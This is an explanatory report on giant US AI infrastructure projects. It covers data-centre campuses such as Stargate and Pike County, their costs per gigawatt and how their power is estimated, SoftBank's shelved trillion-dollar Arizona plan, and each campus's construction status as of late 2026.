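# Giant AI infrastructure projects in the United States: chip supply, national policy and the odds of completion

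## What is an AI hub, and what does it take to build one?

An AI hub is a very large industrial site that either runs artificial-intelligence systems or makes the hardware for them. Since 2025, companies have proposed a series of these sites in the United States, several of them expected to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, has promoted a trillion-dollar complex in Arizona. Its subsidiary SB Energy plans a campus in Pike County, Ohio, supplied by ten gigawatts of new power plants. The tenant would be OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Nearly all of these plans depend on advanced chips made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC.

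Politicians and reporters use the word "hub" for three different kinds of site. The most common is the data-centre campus, a group of buildings full of computers that train AI models and process users' requests. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks these sites through satellite images and permits. It counts buildings as one data centre if they run AI chips, share a hardware owner or an operator, and stand near each other (as a rule of thumb, within ten kilometres).

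Other hubs are complexes of factories that make AI hardware, such as servers and the electrical and cooling equipment around them. SoftBank and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn have a joint venture of this kind in Lordstown, Ohio. The categories can overlap, as Lordstown is also one of the seven US locations of Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre programme of OpenAI, SoftBank and the cloud company Oracle. In *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), Epoch AI expected at most 0.3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity there, out of more than nine for the whole programme.

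The third kind is the fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. TSMC runs fabs in Taiwan and Arizona as a foundry, making chips to other companies' designs. A new campus increases demand for chips, while a new fab increases supply, though only years after work on it begins. A server factory does neither, since it assembles chips made by other companies.

### What stands on a campus

The basic unit is the rack, a metal cabinet a little over two metres tall. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, sells a standard rack with 72 GPUs, the processors that do most of the calculation. Engineers pack the GPUs tightly so that they can exchange data quickly, which concentrates the heat they give off. One of these racks draws over 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, while a rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about ten.

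Air cannot carry that much heat away fast enough, so operators use liquid. A coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a loop of water, which carries it out of the building. Operators can then release the heat through cooling towers or air-cooled chillers. Cooling towers work well but evaporate a lot of water. Air-cooled chillers keep the water in the loop and blow air over refrigerator coils, but they use more electricity. OpenAI has said that the Ohio campus will use a closed-loop, air-cooled system. The fluid in such systems is usually water mixed with propylene glycol, a food additive that stops it from freezing, as Deutscher (2026) explains in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*.

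The equipment outside the buildings includes a substation, rows of backup generators (mostly diesel) and, at many of the newest sites, gas turbines that supply power before the grid connection is ready or in addition to it. Outsiders also use outdoor equipment to measure a campus. Epoch AI's analysts count the chillers and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to calculate the power of the computers inside. They think about 80% of their estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is decent for a method that needs no cooperation from the owner, but the error matters when every gigawatt costs tens of billions of dollars.

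The Ohio plan includes all of this on a much larger scale. Pike County (2026) described up to seventeen data-centre buildings in draft terms for public comment in November. SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*, an application to a federal programme that coordinates permits, covers about 2,700 acres of private land for the buildings, gas plants, substations and power lines.

### Who does what

Several companies work together to build a campus, and it is easy to mistake one company's spending for another's. The Ohio project has most of the usual roles. SB Energy, the developer, builds, owns and operates the data centre. OpenAI is the tenant, under a 20-year lease. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its lease announcement that it will begin paying only as finished capacity becomes available.

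Besides designing the chips, Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and guaranteeing part of the cost of "land, power and shell", the industry's term for everything on the site except the computers. Nvidia argues in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that AI developers such as OpenAI are growing faster than their credit histories can support, so someone with a stronger balance sheet has to back the site financially.

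The chips and the buildings at a campus can have different owners. At Abilene, Texas, the first Stargate site, Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. In Milam County, Texas, SB Energy is the developer and SoftBank is to own the chips. Neither OpenAI nor Nvidia named a buyer for the Ohio chips when they announced the lease in August 2026. This is a large omission because computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of a campus.

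Nvidia designs its products but relies on other companies to make, assemble, package and test them, which it listed as a risk in its Ohio announcement (NVIDIA, 2026). The most important of these companies is TSMC, which could delay every one of these projects even though it receives a small share of the money spent on them. Rasgon, a Bernstein analyst, estimated in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* that TSMC receives about $1.1 billion per gigawatt, or 2.5 to 3% of the capital cost.

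Lenders provide money before a hub earns any rent to repay them. SB Energy told the federal permitting council that it had raised over $17 billion across all its projects from more than 25 banks and other lenders. The utility AEP Ohio is to build the transmission lines at the project's expense.

Federal and county governments are involved through land, permits, funding and taxes. The Department of Energy controls some of the land, a former uranium enrichment plant. The Army Corps of Engineers must decide on a permit for the private land next to it, and the Department of Commerce has awarded funding for the gas plants under a trade agreement with Japan. Pike County's draft terms would exempt each building from property tax for fifteen years, in return for payments of $1.5 billion if all seventeen are built.

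### Gigawatts, and which gigawatts

Companies give the size of a campus in gigawatts because power, more than floor space or the number of chips, limits what a site can do. A site that draws one gigawatt, or a billion watts, uses about as much electricity as a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

A campus's reported size depends on whether it is measured by IT power or facility power. IT power is the power drawn by the GPUs, the servers around them, and the network switches that join the servers. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical system. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the default ratio of facility power to IT power at peak load is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Each of the eight buildings at Abilene has 103 megawatts of IT power (a megawatt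 is a thousandth of a gigawatt) and about 147 megawatts of facility power. The whole site therefore has about 0.8 gigawatts of IT power and 1.2 gigawatts of facility power.

There are three different figures for the size of the Milam County site. Epoch AI projects 857 megawatts of IT power and 1.2 gigawatts of facility power, while SB Energy's website lists about 750 megawatts. In Ohio, the "ten gigawatts" in headlines refers to power generation. Nvidia expects this to support eight gigawatts of IT power, and OpenAI's lease also uses the eight-gigawatt figure.

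### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists a capital cost of $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts of IT power, and its *OpenAI Stargate Milam* lists a projected cost of $32.5 billion for 857 megawatts. Both come to about $37.9 billion per gigawatt.

Epoch AI calculates the cost of every data centre by multiplying its IT power by the same price, $38 billion per gigawatt, so the agreement between the two sites is not independent confirmation. Of that $38 billion, $26 billion goes to servers and networking and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. Rasgon's figures are a better check. If $1.1 billion is 2.5 to 3% of the total, the total is between $37 billion and $44 billion per gigawatt.

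The price per gigawatt also depends on which power is counted. Epoch AI's typical figure drops to about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. In November 2025, Epoch AI published a figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which excludes the switches between servers. It puts IT power at 1.14 times server power, so the November figure equals $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and the estimate has hardly changed since.

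The best-known cost estimate for the Ohio campus is higher. The Information, a technology news site, reported in June 2026 that the campus could cost at least $500 billion at current prices for chips, labour, power and other inputs, according to The News International's *OpenAI eyes major Ohio data center deal with Nvidia support* (2026). That is $50 billion for each of the ten gigawatts, or $62.5 billion for each of the eight gigawatts of IT power. At Epoch AI's price, the eight gigawatts would cost only $304 billion.

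Part of the difference is scope. Epoch AI assumes a site that buys all its electricity from the grid, so its price excludes power plants. The Ohio plan includes $33 billion of gas generation and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. Adding these to Epoch AI's price brings it to $341 billion, still far below the reported sum.

The price of the computers explains more. Nvidia expects 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio to bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue for each generation of equipment, or $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's figure is $26 billion per gigawatt. The table applies both prices to eight gigawatts and uses Epoch AI's figure for land and buildings in both cases.

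| Ohio campus, 8 GW of IT power | At Epoch AI's price for computers | At Nvidia's price for computers |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $208 billion | $282–376 billion |
| Land, buildings, utility works | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| Gas plants and transmission lines | $37 billion | $37 billion |
| Total | $341 billion | about $415–510 billion |

So $500 billion is plausible, though near the top of the range. The June estimate may have treated all ten gigawatts as IT power, since OpenAI and Nvidia published the eight-gigawatt figure only in August. In that case, the project would cost $473 billion to $591 billion at Nvidia's prices, excluding any power plant, which makes $500 billion more plausible.

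Both prices for the computers are estimates. Epoch AI based its figure on a rack that was already being installed in Abilene in 2025, and it applies the same cost per watt to later sites because that cost has stayed almost flat so far. Nvidia's range is for equipment that nobody will install before 2028, and the company published it while explaining to investors why a large guarantee was worth giving. Filling an eight-gigawatt campus with computers once would probably cost between $340 billion and $510 billion. The tenant would then have to replace the chips, probably several times over a 20-year lease, and these figures exclude that cost.

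### Five stages

A cost estimate of this kind describes a finished campus, and most of the giant campuses are a long way from finished. Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power plants around the world, sorts projects by status: announced, pre-construction, construction and operating, with "shelved" for two years without action and "cancelled" for a formal end or four years without progress. Its pre-construction category takes in any project that is seeking permits, land rights or financing. For AI campuses it helps to split that middle ground, because a tenant's signature and a lender's money can arrive far apart. Five stages are enough:

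1. Announced: a company or a government has named a site and a size, and nobody has a binding duty to build or rent it.
2. Contracted: a tenant has signed a lease, usually with conditions.
3. Financed: lenders and investors have committed the money for a particular phase.
4. Under construction: crews are preparing the ground and putting up buildings.
5. Operating: the chips are running and the tenant is using them.

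Parts of a project often move through these stages separately. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene's buildings went into operation one or two at a time between September 2025 and November 2026. Under Pike County's draft terms, SB Energy would pay the county $100 million when construction financing closes for each of the first, third and fifth buildings, which implies that the developer expects to raise the money building by building. Projects also don't always move forward. OpenAI dropped a planned expansion of Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts after the original site was well under way, and Microsoft took up the adjacent site instead.

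A ground-breaking ceremony does not reliably show what stage a project has reached. The Department of Energy reported a ground-breaking in Ohio on 20 March 2026, with the energy secretary present. About five months later, SB Energy's prospectus for its planned share sale described two smaller Texas projects as under construction and the Ohio campus as still "under development", as Four Points News reported in *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026). OpenAI had signed its lease by then, so the campus counts as contracted, on condition that the permits, environmental reviews, infrastructure and financing all come through.

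The gas plants are further behind. SB Energy wrote in the same prospectus that nobody had yet financed, built or contracted them, and that another SoftBank affiliate was responsible for developing them. Latitude Media, in *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026), reported these statements alongside the $430 billion backlog of data-centre contracts held by SB Energy, which had no data centres in operation.

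A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so a project can remain at the announcement stage until it is too late to open on time. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate found that up to 11 gigawatts of data-centre capacity due worldwide that year had been announced but showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

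A headline sum is best judged by how much of it has reached each stage. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in Ohio in 2028, largely on existing grid infrastructure. Everything after that needs new power plants and lines. If the 800 megawatts are IT power, the first phase is about the size of Abilene and would cost about $30 billion at Epoch AI's price.

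## What became of the trillion-dollar plan for Arizona?

SoftBank's plan for Arizona, known inside the company as Project Crystal Land, never reached even the first of these stages. Almost everything the public knows about it comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The Information noted that SoftBank declined to comment when the story came out. By December 2026 there was no sign of construction, and the first $130 billion or so of the Japanese money that SoftBank had hoped to use was going to projects in other states.

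### An earlier search for trillions

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had already pursued a larger plan. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about spending $5 trillion to $7 trillion to expand the world's chipmaking. The investors would pay for new fabs, established chipmakers such as TSMC would run them, and OpenAI would promise to be a major customer. Worldwide chip sales in 2023 were about $527 billion, so $7 trillion was more than thirteen times the industry's annual revenue. Altman has denied saying that OpenAI was raising that much.

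Altman discussed the idea with TSMC and Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder and chief executive. The New York Times reported later that year that TSMC's executives thought it was absurd and took to calling Altman a "podcasting bro". No fabs came of it, and in January 2025 OpenAI and SoftBank instead announced Stargate, which uses chips but doesn't make them. Altman's plan had depended on TSMC agreeing to run fabs that it had not chosen to build, and Son faced much the same problem a year later.

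### A Shenzhen north of Phoenix

Son's plan first appeared in the press in March 2025, when the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that he wanted to create AI industrial parks across the United States and might invest more than $1 trillion, according to The Edge Malaysia's *SoftBank may pledge US$1 tril for AI effort in US*. Robots would probably run the factories because the US is short of workers.

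By June the parks had become a single complex in Arizona, still with a planned cost of a trillion dollars. Son's model was Shenzhen, the Chinese city where much of the world's electronics industry is concentrated, according to Bloomberg Law's *Masa Son Pitches $1 Trillion US AI Hub to TSMC, Trump Team* (2025). A company in Shenzhen can design a product, buy the parts and find a factory to assemble it without leaving the city. Son hoped to bring that kind of manufacturing to the United States, perhaps including production lines for AI-powered industrial robots.

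The fullest account came six months later in *Masayoshi Son Hammers Out High-Tech Factories Plan With White House*, a Wall Street Journal report by Whelan, Brown and Dawsey. Son began pitching the idea to senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in the spring of 2025, and took it to President Trump in person that summer. He described a development the size of Los Angeles, with fabs full of robots, plants for packaging chips (joining processors and memory into one working unit), processing plants, and housing for workers and managers.

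Son's site would have been about the size of Los Angeles, or 300,000 acres, which is strangely large for a trillion dollars. TSMC's Phoenix campus is planned to hold twelve fabs and packaging plants on 2,000 acres, at a total cost that TSMC puts at $265 billion, according to *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab* (Faisal, 2026). At that cost per acre, a trillion dollars would fill about 7,500 acres, or 2.5% of the site. So either most of Son's city would have been housing, cheaper factories and open desert, or a trillion dollars was far too little.

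Son wanted TSMC, which makes about 90% of the world's advanced AI chips, to take part in the project, but Bloomberg could not establish what role he had in mind for it. SoftBank also asked whether Samsung, the South Korean maker of memory and processors, was interested, but its intended role was also unclear.

TSMC indicated that it wasn't interested, Whelan and colleagues reported. They did not give its reasons, but two are easy to guess. SoftBank had little to offer, because TSMC had its own site in Phoenix and plenty of customers, and in March 2025 it had already raised its planned American investment from $65 billion to $165 billion. Son also hoped the project would eventually include foundries able to compete with the Asian companies that dominate the business, so TSMC would have been helping to set up a rival.

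In August SoftBank invested $2 billion in Intel, an American chipmaker that has fabs near Phoenix and was trying to win foundry customers from TSMC. Intel could in principle have taken TSMC's place in the plan, but it was hardly strong enough to be the main company in a trillion-dollar city. It was struggling badly enough that the US government took a 10% stake in it soon after SoftBank's investment.

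### Son's case, and the trouble with robots

Son expects demand for AI to far exceed current plans. In July 2026 he said that AI would need $5 trillion of investment a year by 2040, and he called questions about a bubble absurd (Stanciuc, 2026, *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*). At that rate, Crystal Land's whole budget would cover about ten weeks of spending. In a 2026 letter on SoftBank Group's investor pages, Son also wrote that he intends to spend his seventies bringing about artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.

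The forecast is a reason to build many factories, but not to put them together in Arizona. For that, Son relies on the example of Shenzhen. The argument has some force, since TSMC developed in a government-planned science park in Taiwan. Taiwan's science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, has offered to help the United States set up industrial parks, including by attracting companies and linking them to universities, according to Tom's Hardware's *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son wants to build ‘Trump Industrial Parks’*. But the Asian clusters grew over decades, as suppliers moved in to be near existing customers. Son's city would have needed to attract suppliers and customers at the same time, and the most important company had turned him down.

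The robots were supposed to make up for the shortage of workers, but soon after the Bloomberg report, The Information pointed out that much of the supply chain for humanoid robots is in China. A humanoid has a motor in nearly every joint. Most of those motors need rare-earth magnets, and China makes almost all of these magnets. When China restricted exports of them in April 2025, Elon Musk said the restrictions were affecting production of Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. An American Shenzhen that relied on humanoids would therefore start out dependent on China, the country it was meant to compete with.

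This objection is weaker for ordinary industrial robots, the fixed arms that weld car bodies and move parts, which are what Bloomberg's sources described. Japanese and European companies have made them for decades, and in 2025 SoftBank agreed to buy one of the largest such businesses, the robotics division of the Swiss company ABB, for $5.4 billion. Robot arms also use the magnets, so that problem remains. But Son had a plausible source of robots outside China, while he had no comparable source of advanced chips without TSMC.

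### From one city to many parks

Son needed land as well as partners, and he talked with officials about making the Arizona site one of Trump's "Freedom Cities". Trump first suggested these new high-tech cities on federal land in March 2023. Arizona suited the idea because the federal government owns almost 40% of the state, according to Gizmodo's *Softbank CEO Wants to Build ‘Trump Industrial Parks’ on Federal Land*. The administration considered an executive order to advance Freedom Cities, but that effort had slowed by December 2025.

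Officials began to favour a network of "Trump Industrial Parks" around the country instead. Son rewrote his proposal to match, dropping the housing and the futuristic robotics. SoftBank would help arrange the construction, Japanese companies would supply much of the expertise, and the federal government would own the factories once they were built. The first factories would make fibre-optic cable, power transformers and other data-centre equipment, and AI chips would come in a later phase. Son approached three Japanese manufacturers, Toshiba, Murata and Fujikura, about investing.

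The new version was much easier to build. Electrical transformers can be made without TSMC's help, and SoftBank would not have to find all the money, because Son wanted to pay for the first phase from the $550 billion that Japan had committed to American projects in a trade deal. But the new version also did much less to settle who will make the chips. Whelan and colleagues thought even this version was far from certain. It would probably need enormous sums beyond the Japanese money, along with approvals to use federal land, and nobody had decided what each factory would make or who would build it.

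The *Joint Fact Sheet for Japan-U.S. Investment*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in October 2025, had set out the American and Japanese governments' list of projects that might qualify for the money. The Journal's reporters saw a heavy overlap with Crystal Land. The list included Fujikura for optical cable, Toshiba for transformers and power modules, and Murata for up to $15 billion of electronic components and batteries. SoftBank's own entry was for up to $25 billion of large-scale power infrastructure. But the governments only welcomed companies' "interest", and they listed no chip fab or robot factory.

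### Where the money went

SoftBank's part of the plan turned into a power project. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced the first three projects under the Japanese commitment, worth $36 billion: an oil export facility in Texas, an industrial diamond plant in Georgia and a gas power plant in Ohio (BNN Bloomberg, *Trump says Japan to invest in energy, industrial projects*, 2026). Most of the money is for the Ohio plant, which is to supply SoftBank's Pike County campus.

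The second round, in March, was also about energy. It included up to $40 billion for small nuclear reactors in Tennessee and Alabama and up to $33 billion for gas plants in Pennsylvania and Texas, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

The third round, in October, went to a chip project by GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, rather than SoftBank. The project consists of two plants in New York costing up to $21 billion, according to Tuoi Tre News' *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (2026). Japan is to help finance the first plant, at around $10 billion. GlobalFoundries stopped pursuing the most advanced process nodes (generations of chipmaking technology) in 2018, so it cannot replace TSMC as a maker of AI processors.

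Arizona got nothing in any of the three rounds, but some of Crystal Land's intended partners reappeared in Ohio. SoftBank Group's *Launch of the “Portsmouth Consortium”* (2026) names 21 companies that intend to take part in the Pike County project, including Toshiba, Murata and Fujikura. Seven of the 21 are banks, and thirteen of the other fourteen had been on the governments' list the previous October.

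Son seems to have found a customer for the suppliers he had gathered for the industrial parks. This is an inference, because SoftBank did not mention Crystal Land when it launched the consortium. It would also be a big change of purpose, since the parks were meant to make cables and transformers in the United States, while a campus in Ohio only has to buy them, wherever they are made.

The Lordstown plant is the closest SoftBank has come to the kind of factory in the revised plan. SoftBank bought it from Foxconn, which was to keep running it, for $375 million in August 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *SoftBank buys Ohio plant for AI push*. The purchase is weak evidence that the industrial parks are progressing, because SoftBank made it for Stargate, months before the Journal described the parks.

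SoftBank is now planning a company called Roze that would use robots to help build data centres, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April. The plan is more modest than a city of automated fabs, and SoftBank already has data centre projects where it could use the robots.

Entities tied to SoftBank bought 4,709 acres in Milam County, Texas, on the site of a former aluminium smelter, according to The Real Deal's *SoftBank tied to detail-sparse land purchase in Milam County* (2026). Nobody has explained what the land is for, but SB Energy's Stargate campus is in the same county, so more data centres seem likelier than a factory town.

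Son has moved on to other projects, at least in public. In March 2026 he stood with Lutnick in Ohio and said he would put $500 billion into a single data-centre campus there, according to Bloomberg Government's *SoftBank's Son Says Ohio Data Center to Be $500 Billion Project* (2026). At SoftBank's annual meeting in June he named AI models, chips, infrastructure and robotics as the company's priorities, according to Xinhua's *SoftBank's CEO outlines 4 pillars to drive AI expansion*. All four were part of Crystal Land or the business around it, but the large data-centre projects listed in Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* are in Ohio and France. A short summary could easily leave out a plan that was still private, but after eighteen months one would expect an active trillion-dollar project to have a site, a partner or a budget line.

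Arizona is getting a good deal of the chipmaking that Son described, but from TSMC, the company that turned him down. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Phoenix fab on 4 December 2026, with Trump in attendance. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion for the campus, which would bring the potential total to $365 billion, according to *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026). Trump gave the same total, but Faisal reported that TSMC said within hours that the figure was still $265 billion. The lower figure is safer to use unless TSMC revises it.

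## Which giant data-centre campuses are being built, and how far has each got?

Stargate is much further along than SoftBank's plan for Arizona. OpenAI launched the programme in January 2025, aiming to build ten gigawatts of computing infrastructure for $500 billion over four years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to build five more Stargate data centers in the US* (2025). With nearly half of that time gone, the first site, at Abilene in Texas, is running at or close to full power, and work has begun at the other six.

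OpenAI announced five more sites in September 2025: Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Lordstown in Ohio, and a Midwestern site later identified as Port Washington, Wisconsin. It put planned capacity at seven gigawatts over the next three years, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces five new sites for Stargate data center project* (2025). The next site, in Saline Township, Michigan, brought the plan to more than eight gigawatts and $450 billion, Reuters reported.

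### Who is building Stargate

Several separate deals are called Stargate. In the largest, OpenAI and Oracle agreed in July 2025 to invest more than $300 billion in 4.5 gigawatts of new capacity, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*. The deal covers sites in Shackelford County, Doña Ana County, Port Washington and Saline Township. That is about $67 billion per gigawatt, far above the $38 billion Epoch AI assumes, so the total probably includes several years of running costs as well as construction.

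Oracle is to own the chips at those four sites, as it does at Abilene, but other companies put up the buildings. Vantage is developing the Shackelford County and Port Washington sites, and Related Digital is developing the one in Saline Township. Stack Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets are building the New Mexico campus. Oracle will lease it from BorderPlex for 18 years, with OpenAI as the final customer, according to Cleanview, a research firm that tracks data centres and their power supply. SoftBank has the smaller share of the chips, those at Milam County and Lordstown.

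Whether the seven sites would provide the promised ten gigawatts depends on whether OpenAI meant facility power or IT power. Epoch AI's projections come to about 9.5 gigawatts of facility power, which is close, but less than seven gigawatts of IT power. At Epoch AI's standard price, the sites would cost roughly $260 billion, about half of the $500 billion.

### Measuring a campus from outside

Companies announce plans more readily than progress, so most of the figures in this section are Epoch AI's estimates. Its analysts start with free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite, which are blurry but frequent enough to show when crews clear land and finish roofs. They then buy sharper commercial images, in which a pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, to count the fans on the cooling equipment. The calculation is simple:

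IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system also has to remove. Epoch AI estimates the capacity per unit with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. At a Google site in Omaha, for example, its analysts saw seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit for the site converts to about 212 megawatts.

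That is an unusually close match. An estimate based on the specifications alone could be off by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but the analysts had tuned the model on those same cases, so it may be less accurate for a new site.

A chip count gives a better estimate when one is available. The analysts multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip, then allow for the rest of the computing equipment. For Abilene, six sources, including chip counts, cooling equipment and company statements, gave estimates of 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building. The analysts settled on 147.

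The cooling method can give badly wrong power estimates if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building. The method also doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no visible fans outside. Outsiders would struggle to repeat some of the work, because Epoch AI has published its power calculations without detailed instructions for analysing the images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

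### When is a building running?

It is harder to tell from satellite images when the computers inside a finished building have started work. On 17 April 2026 Epoch AI estimated Abilene's facility power at 0.6 gigawatts because it believed four of the eight buildings were operating. The third and fourth had looked complete in a satellite image from March. But on 22 April Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, which matches the IT power of two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* corrects the estimate to about 0.3 gigawatts of facility power.

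In the autumn, Epoch AI's estimate was too low instead. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI kept its figure at 421 megawatts until 28 October, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

Companies' statements also need checking. Crusoe announced at the end of September 2025 that both buildings in Abilene's first phase were live. A satellite image from that week still showed trucks and construction equipment around the second building, so Epoch AI dated that building's opening to December.

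Abilene currently has an estimated 824 megawatts of IT power, of which 618 are well supported. The other 206 are a reasonable guess that assumes the last two buildings started up around 1 November. Epoch AI based that date on how long an earlier building had taken. Its latest high-resolution image is from July, and Oracle gave no date for those buildings in September.

At Prometheus, Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio, some of the computers are in large weatherproof tents. An infrared drone survey of six tents on 31 August showed hot roof vents on four, which is better evidence that computers are running than a finished roof would be. The turbines at the power plant next door were running at about 69% of capacity, close to the two thirds expected with four of the six tents in use. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* gives 471 megawatts of IT power for the site on that date. Its figure of 676 megawatts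 for the end of November is a projection based on the power plants' planned opening dates.

### Where the campuses stand

The table gives each campus's IT power in gigawatts and its status at the start of December 2026. The planned figures are Epoch AI's projections, except those for Hyperion, Pike County and Cochise County, which are the companies' own totals. Most of the dates are also estimates.

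| Campus | Main user | Planned | Running | Stage | Next dated milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stargate** | | | | | |
| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 0.82 | 0.82 | Operating | None: all eight buildings probably open |
| Shackelford County, Texas | OpenAI | 1.40 | 0 | Under construction | First building, August 2027 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | OpenAI | 1.75 | 0 | Under construction | Whole site, end of 2028 |
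| Milam County, Texas | OpenAI | 0.86 | 0 | Under construction | Whole site, end of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | OpenAI | 0.90 | 0 | Under construction | Whole site, end of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | OpenAI | 0.99 | 0 | Under construction | Whole site, end of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | OpenAI | Under 0.3 (facility power) | 0 | Some land cleared | None |
| **Other campuses** | | | | | |
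| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1.53 | 1.25 | Operating, expanding | Third building, February 2027 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | Anthropic | 1.93 | 1.04 | Operating, expanding | 14 more buildings, March 2028 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 1.02 | 0.68 | Operating, expanding | Next building, January 2027 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft, probably OpenAI | 0.64 | 0.64 | Operating | None: complete |
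| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft, probably OpenAI | 2.26 | 0.37 | Operating, expanding | Second building, February 2027 |
| Abilene expansion, Texas | Probably Microsoft | 0.67 | 0 | Under construction | Whole site, late 2027 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 5.0 | 0 | Under construction | First 1.1 GW, end of 2028 |
| Pike County, Ohio | OpenAI | 8.0 | 0 | Contracted | First 0.8 GW, 2028 |
| Cochise County, Arizona | SpaceX | Up to 6.0 | 0 | Announced | County hearing, 9 December 2026 |

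The largest campus in operation is Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. It belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Crews began clearing land there in February 2025, and the site reached 946 megawatts less than 16 months later, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Abilene took about 27 months to reach 618 megawatts. Musk's company had a head start because it began with an existing building, and it installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval.

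Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* argues that Stargate's problem is more general. The builders at Abilene took 12 months from the start of work above ground to Crusoe's announcement that the first two buildings were operational, faster than any other project Cleanview had measured. But Stargate's developers are also building 6.8 gigawatts of their own power generation, so they have power plants to finish as well as data centres.

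New Carlisle, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic, has about a quarter more IT power than Abilene but less computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts its capacity at 818,000 H100-equivalents (the output of that many Nvidia H100 chips), while Abilene has about a million. New Carlisle uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than the Nvidia chips at Abilene.

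Anthropic mostly uses sites that belong to other companies. In May 2026 it signed an agreement for all of Colossus 1, an older 340-megawatt SpaceXAI site, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Anthropic (2025) also announced its own $50 billion investment with the developer Fluidstack in Texas and New York, with sites opening through 2026. A site that Epoch AI lists as Anthropic Lake Mariner reached an estimated 210 megawatts at the end of October.

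Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta is further along than the one in Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* reports that all four buildings there have been running since June, while the Wisconsin campus has opened only one. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* projected that the Wisconsin campus would have four buildings drawing 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027. By May 2026, crews were regrading the land for nine smaller ones. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now projects about 2.3 gigawatts of IT power, or perhaps 2.7 of facility power, in mid-2028.

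Three buildings at Meta's Hyperion campus looked complete from above in September 2026, with their cooling nearly installed, but the campus has no power yet. Epoch AI doesn't expect the three to run at full capacity until the utility Entergy finishes two gas plants, which it hopes to do by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects only 2.1 gigawatts by the end of 2029, so Meta's planned five gigawatts are further off.

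### A lost tenant and a factory

OpenAI and Oracle dropped their plan to expand the Abilene campus in March 2026, after negotiations dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Meta then considered leasing the expansion site from Crusoe, in talks that Nvidia helped arrange. Microsoft had taken the site by the end of the month, according to O'Brien's *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (2026).

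The published sizes of the expansion fit together once facility power is distinguished from IT power. Epoch AI first described a 900-megawatt site, counting facility power, and its *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects 672 megawatts of IT power. The roughly 700 megawatts reported in The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind* is therefore probably IT power too.

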